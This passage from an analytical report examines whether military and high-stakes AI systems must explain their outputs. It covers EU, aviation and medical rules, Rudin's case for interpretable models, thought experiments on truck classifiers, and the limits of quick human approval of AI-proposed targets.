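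The Act's right to an explanation covers most uses on its high-risk list but not safety components in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It entitles a person affected by a decision to learn what part the system played and what the decision was mainly based on. A bank could arguably comply without showing how its model weighed each item, so a refused borrower may be entitled to a fuller explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

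The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so it would no longer cover the truck classifier if border police began using the classifier to find smugglers' trucks.

The EU AI Act generally forbids anyone to act on a system's identification of a person at a distance, such as a face match from camera footage, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can relax this rule for police and border authorities. The Act does not require this confirmation for a match that leads to a military strike, so an army that wants two people to check has to adopt the rule itself.

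Most of these protections also do not apply yet. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment that set these dates took effect on 27 July. Until the duties start, a rejected borrower must rely mainly on the GDPR.

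### Separate explanations for engineers and crews

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to drawing the distinction that the missile-launcher example requires. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, dated March 2024, defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of details and with appropriate timing". None of the four military wordings in the table includes timing.

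EASA distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need one that helps them examine the model during development or after an event, so it can be long and technical. This kind depends on recorded data. Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explanations while they work. Designers must consider how much time these users have and how much detail they can take in, so that the explanation does not become another task in an emergency.

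For the truck classifier, the engineers' package could contain the weights, the training photographs and tests on many backgrounds. The crew's version might be a single line, such as "Label unreliable: changes to fuel truck on grass." If a supplier met one requirement but failed the other, the army would know which explanation needed fixing. EASA's paper is guidance, not law, but in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on turning its work on trustworthy AI into more formal specifications.

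Medical regulators also distinguish between readers, but they ask for less explanation. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator jointly published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. If the logic is unavailable, a hospital can still learn which patients the manufacturer tested the device on, how often the device was wrong and where it tends to fail.

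A US statute gives explanations a more definite legal effect by accepting a doctor's own review as a substitute for regulation in some cases. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from the FDA's medical device rules. Among other conditions, the doctor must be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so a medical version of the truck classifier could not qualify, however good its saliency maps were.

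### What an affected person can demand

CK could ask the company for reasons, complain to an authority when the answer was inadequate, and go to court. The family of the fuel truck's driver has no comparable right under any of the military texts. The American and British principles concern an army's own personnel, and the NATO principle names no recipient. The June memorandum expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Even the Senate's proposed records would mainly help the armed forces, investigators and Congress.

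Requirements also differ within the United States between civilian and national security uses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires civilian US agencies that use high-impact AI to give affected people access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Under the June memorandum, officials are to align the rules for national security systems with that policy only "to the extent appropriate".

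Human rights law partly fills the gap for countries that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights' 2021 decision in *Hanan v. Germany* concerned a strike that resembles the truck example. In 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered the bombing of two fuel tankers that insurgents had seized near Kunduz. The bombs killed civilians, including the applicant's two sons. The court held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths effectively and had done so.

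The father had a right to an investigation, which is less than CK's right to an explanation. That right also arose only after the strike, so the investigation depended on what investigators could reconstruct. German prosecutors closed the criminal case largely because they concluded that the colonel had believed only insurgents were present. He had relied on an informant's reports, passed on by people investigators could question. If he had based that belief on a classifier's output instead, investigators would have needed the stored photograph, the model and a copy of the screen he saw.

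## Whether high-stakes use requires an explanation at all

Suppose a truck classifier is right 99 times out of 100, but nobody can explain any of its labels. Without it, an army may fall back on analysts who make more mistakes, some of which will kill people, but a commander who uses it will order strikes that he can justify only by citing its accuracy rate.

### The argument from justification

The usual case for requiring an explanation goes like this:

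1. A commander must be able to justify a strike.
2. To justify it, she needs reasons.
3. A score such as 0.93 is not a reason.
4. Therefore the system that produced the score must supply an explanation.

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, makes a legal version of this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The law of war requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and to take precautions such as verifying the target. Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly do any of this if she doesn't know what the software's output is based on.

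Most people would agree that a commander must be able to justify a strike, but she may not have to supply the whole justification herself. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume the state has checked the legality of the systems it issues, and may use them within the limits it has set. That moves part of the burden to the army's reviewers, but not all of it, because finding a classifier lawful does not establish that a particular truck is a launcher, just as approving a rifle does not settle whom a soldier may shoot.

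The user of a system needs reasons to believe a label, but those reasons need not describe what produced it. A nurse who reads 39°C on a thermometer has good reason to think the patient has a fever, even if she doesn't know how the thermometer works. Similarly, if 97 of 100 trucks labelled "launcher" in tests under the same conditions were launchers, that is a reason to believe the label.

A calibrated score with a relevant test record can be a reason, though a bare score is not, as the Air Force trial with the unfamiliar sensor angle showed. This works for recognising objects but much less well for recommending strikes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), militaries are bringing AI into decisions about what force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. The output "strike recommended, 0.93" would combine a factual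 claim about the truck with a judgement about how much risk to bystanders its destruction is worth. Testers can check the factual claim against what soldiers find on the ground, but they have no comparable way to check the judgement. The commander must either know what went into the recommendation or make that judgement herself.

The conclusion follows only if her reasons must come from the system, but a second drone could also supply them. The argument therefore supports a weaker requirement, that she have reasons she can defend, whether they come from an explanation, a test record that fits the conditions or independent evidence. An explanation is necessary when she has neither of the other two, which may happen often in war.

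### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts the need for reasons but wants engineers to build models that people can follow from the start, rather than add explanations to an opaque model afterwards. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace the model, and that any other explanation is sometimes wrong without anyone knowing when.

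Her dilemma is persuasive against a second model that imitates the first, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. "The label changes to fuel truck when the background is grass" can be a correct report of a test, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the classifier.

Rudin's best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

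- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. CORELS keeps its models short by searching for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that misclassifies 34% of cases scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, and a list of 20 rules that misclassifies 30% scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The algorithm chooses the shorter list because its score is lower.

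Short models are also less prone to clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries independently, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three. People can also see what a short model omits. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a commander who has intelligence that a classifier lacks can't tell whether to adjust its score if she doesn't know what it considers.

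COMPAS is weaker evidence about accuracy than it seems. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret formula did no better than a public one, not that readable models can match neural networks. Her work on failures in New York's electrical grid is more relevant. Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Because her team could interpret the results, it found and corrected faults in the data. This improved performance much more, and the most accurate models the team found were simple.

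However, criminal records and cable inspections come as tables of meaningful facts, while a photograph is millions of pixel values, and three rules about individual pixels would be useless. In an interview with The Edge Malaysia (2021), the INSEAD professor Theodoros Evgeniou called opaque models "by far the best" for accuracy in medical imaging, though the gap tends to be small for simpler data. Rudin also acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is harder to define, but she maintains that engineers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

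An engineer could, for instance, write the rule "a launch rail and no hose reel means a launcher". The rule is easy to read, but a neural network would still have to find the rail. Rules are even less able to replace neural networks for language, since no short list of rules can translate an intercepted message as well as a large language model.

Rudin suggests a law that would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under the version in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), an organisation using an opaque model would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. A supplier of image classifiers could hardly prove that, because someone might build one later. Rudin's milder proposal, which would require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, would suit an army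 better because it would measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for the classifier in question. DARPA had only sketched that trade-off.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Some bioethicists reject a general demand for explanations because medicine has often done without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before researchers discovered how it works, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments backed by convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group,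 and the researchers stopped the trial early.

On this view, an opaque system is acceptable if people test it on the exact task, compare it with current practice, use it only for that task and keep checking it. The pneumonia model described earlier could then have helped doctors find patients who needed more than normal care, provided nobody used it to decide whom to treat first.

Boothby worries that a system may pass its tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He grants that people make mistakes too, but argues that armies can identify and learn from human errors, whereas they may be unable to find out what went wrong in an AI system. He overstates this contrast, because engineers can rerun a stored classifier on thousands of altered photographs but cannot test an analyst's memory of a past decision in the same way.

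Testing also has limits in war, because an army may have too few test examples, such as photographs of enemy launchers. If a classifier makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its users can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. An army that wants to show an error rate below one in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a mistake, and another 3,000 for each new set of conditions.

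Average performance does not show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, warn that systems which match people on average can still make errors that seem nonsensical to a person. Most importantly, an enemy can adapt quickly to defeat a system, for example by repainting its trucks overnight. The human body does not adapt to defeat aspirin. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, so doctors have to keep testing those drugs, but resistance develops more slowly than an enemy can change its tactics.

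### The handler and the dog

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations help the engineers who design and repair a system far more than the soldiers who use it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI at all. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar emissions, and its users mainly need to know when it works. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. If someone oversees it, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a long one takes more time than combat allows.

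Wood would rather have armies pair each opaque system with a trained handler, as they do with combat dogs. A handler can't inspect a dog's mind but learns to predict what it will do. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including one for food that might be nearby and one for food that Buddy knows is there. He could tell a stranger that the second is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better than the handler but be worse at predicting what this particular dog will do. Wood fears that armies will treat explainability as an "ethical check box" and hand systems to people who barely know them.

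He cites the downing of Iran Air Flight 655, which killed 290 people, as a failure of teamwork unrelated to opacity. In the account he quotes, overconfidence in the ship's combat system contributed to the accident. Kahn and colleagues use the same accident as an example of too little trust, so it is poor evidence of either too much trust or too little. Neither account attributes the accident to a missing explanation.

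The analogy with dogs fails in two ways. A supplier can replace a classifier overnight with a version that fails on different trucks, without changing what the analyst's screen looks like, whereas a handler keeps working with the same dog. The handler also sees what the dog does, while an analyst may get no such feedback. Wood expected most military AI to be simple enough to be transparent, which fits missiles better than targeting software that contains a large language model.

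Wood does not oppose explanations, and his point about engineers is strong. If engineers discover before deployment that a label depends on sand, they can fix the classifier or restrict its use, and the commander benefits without seeing a saliency map.

### Predictable and understandable

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates two needs that the other positions tend to trade off against each other. A system should do what people expect, and it should do so for intelligible reasons. A well-trained dog does what people expect, but its reasons are not intelligible to them. With a simple program, users may understand every rule and still be unable to predict its behaviour, because they do not know what it will encounter.

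Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, the people who send it in can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is inside. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier, and that armies need only predict what a system will do in a given situation. That is a fair answer for tunnels, but it is less reassuring for image classifiers, because changes to an image that no person can see may count as a different situation.

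The 2023 paper *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance. Suppose one classifier is right 90% of the time and makes all its mistakes in snow, while another is right 95% of the time but makes mistakes that nobody can foresee. A commander can avoid all of the first classifier's mistakes by switching it off when it snows. It is much less clear how much predictability or performance a weapon needs. UNIDIR's 2020 study *Mystery Machines* acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what the appropriate thresholds were or how to measure and enforce them.

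### A reliable detector and a change of tactics

Two thought experiments show what an explanation can add to a good test record and what drawbacks it can have. In the first, 990 of the last 1,000 trucks that an unexplained detector labelled "launcher" were launchers. Nobody knows that the detector relies on the desert background. Overnight the enemy moves most of its launchers into towns and parks fuel trucks in the desert. The next morning, only 60% of the detector's "launcher" labels are right.

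The commander's evidence looks the same as it did the day before. She still has a reason to believe each label, but that reason is based on conditions that no longer exist. If soldiers check the first five trucks, the chance that all five labels are right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the checks will probably reveal the change. But if they can check only after a strike, on average two of the five strikes will have hit the wrong vehicle.

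Suppose instead that engineers had discovered a month earlier that the detector relied on sand. An intelligence officer who saw fuel trucks moving into the desert would then have known to distrust the detector before the first strike. The explanation would not have had to appear on the analyst's screen or concern any particular photograph. A faithful explanation can add to a system's test record by showing which changes would make the system wrong.

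Other safeguards might have worked too. A second drone could have identified the trucks without anyone understanding the detector. But an alarm for unfamiliar images might not have gone off, because sand trucks and fuel trucks were both familiar.

### An explained detector that makes more mistakes

In the second thought experiment, an army must choose between two detectors to label 500 launchers and 500 fuel trucks. The first gives no explanations and mislabels 5% of each kind. An analyst accepts all of its labels because she has no other information. The second explains its labels but mislabels 10% of each kind. The analyst checks every "launcher" label it gives and rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones, but also 20 of the 450 right ones. As in the earlier example, the commander considers a mistaken strike 19 times as bad as a missed launcher.

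| | Unexplained detector | Explained detector, labels followed | Explained detector, labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel trucks struck | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Launchers missed | 25 | 50 | 70 |
| Total cost, counting a missed launcher as 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 450 |

The less accurate detector is the better choice, but only because the analyst uses its explanations well. If she rejected 27 of the wrong labels instead of 30, the cost would rise to 507 and the army should choose the unexplained detector. The experiments on reliance described earlier give little reason to assume she would catch more than half of the mistakes.

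A fuel truck driver would make the same calculation. His chance of dying is 5% with the unexplained detector, 4% with the explained one if the analyst checks it carefully, and 10% if she merely follows it.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Armies are already choosing whether to require an explanation. During the war between the United States and Iran earlier in 2026, the Maven Smart System ran Anthropic's language model Claude. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says the system helped to generate and prioritise targets at a pace that would have been inconceivable five years earlier. At a Senate hearing in late April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

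These statements establish that software helped choose and rank targets, but not which strikes depended on it, what reasons its users saw or how often they rejected a proposal. The ranking would need its own explanation, because an analyst who learns why the software classified a building as a depot still doesn't know why it ranked that building above 40 others.

Armies seldom publish such details. *Through a Glass, Darkly* reports that little has been disclosed about the AI systems used in conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Gaza, and that there is no clear guidance on how well commanders must understand them. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

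Some coverage associates AI targeting with a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In Oliverio's report on a congressional hearing, for example, the words "AI-enabled decisions" link to an article about a strike on a school. Such a link does not establish that software proposed the school as a target. To show that, investigators would need to find out how the building got onto a target list, which data supported the entry and what the reviewers saw before approving it.

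The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House of Representatives body that cannot pass laws, held the hearing on 16 September. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and no Pentagon official. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time, and said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

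Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted legislators to worry less about how autonomous a system is. Oliverio reports that he urged them to ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether people can audit its decisions afterwards. These questions would apply to the truck classifier, which a definition of autonomous weapons might not cover. Chapa's testimony is informed opinion, and it doesn't show how often real reviewers approve a mistake.

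### Is a three-minute approval a judgement?

In the fictional strike described by Airwars, the software gives reasons for the phone owner's score of seven. The analyst can see two posts on Telegram, two on Facebook, the share of the man's contacts on each of two networks who belong to the opposing army, six phone calls and three trips near a base. She has three minutes to check these 15 items, or 12 seconds each. She can't verify a translation in that time, or find out whether the calls were to a cousin. A better explanation might direct her to the two or three items that raised the score most, but she would still need time and an independent source to check them.

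Review also becomes harder as the number of targets grows. Sullivan cites Israeli officials who credited an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", with raising the number of potential targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. At that rate, an army would need about 730 times as many hours of review to spend as long on each target as before.

Approval is a judgement only if the person could have refused for a reason. One way to test this is to insert a proposal with a visible mistake, such as a fuel truck misidentified despite its exposed hose reel, and see whether the analyst rejects it. If she approves every such proposal, her approval puts her name on the record but does not protect the truck's driver. An army could run this test in exercises and measure how the rejection rate changes when analysts have three minutes, ten minutes or an hour to decide.

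A quick approval can still be part of a real judgement if people asked the necessary questions earlier. Crews of automated air defences, which Summers considers the closest precedent, set limits in advance and let the system engage within them. A commander could decide in the morning to approve strikes only on launchers that are outside towns and that two different sensors have identified. Confirming those conditions in the afternoon may take seconds. But this works only while the morning's assumptions hold, and deciding whether to strike a truck in a populated area depends on more circumstances than deciding whether to intercept a missile approaching a ship.

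### Using AI to strengthen review

Militaries can speed up targeting without reducing review. Summers argues that Western militaries can't keep their present model of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, using the technology that speeds up targeting to improve the quality of oversight too. He also wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements humans should continue to make. British targeting doctrine already separates two such judgements. A legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or lead local people to stop cooperating with an army, and an explanation of why a classifier labelled an object as a launcher does not help anyone judge those risks.

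Suppose a strike on a truck must happen within 70 minutes. If analysts need 60 minutes to find the truck, they have ten left for review. If software finds it in five minutes, they have 65 minutes to question the result. The gain disappears if the commander uses the saved time to strike six more trucks. Whether AI strengthens review therefore depends on an order only a commander can give, such as a minimum review time for each target or a daily limit on targets.

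Software can also do some of the reviewing. It could search for evidence against a proposal, warn that the latest picture of a warehouse is three years old, or redo every label with a different background. Summers suggests this as a direction for reform, but an army would have to test whether such checks catch real mistakes.

The value of a separate check depends heavily on its independence from the classifier. If a classifier is wrong about 5% of the trucks it calls launchers and the check catches 80% of those mistakes, about 1% of the launcher labels are undetected errors. If the check relies on the same desert background as the classifier, it may catch none of the mistakes, and the analyst will see two systems agree on the wrong label.
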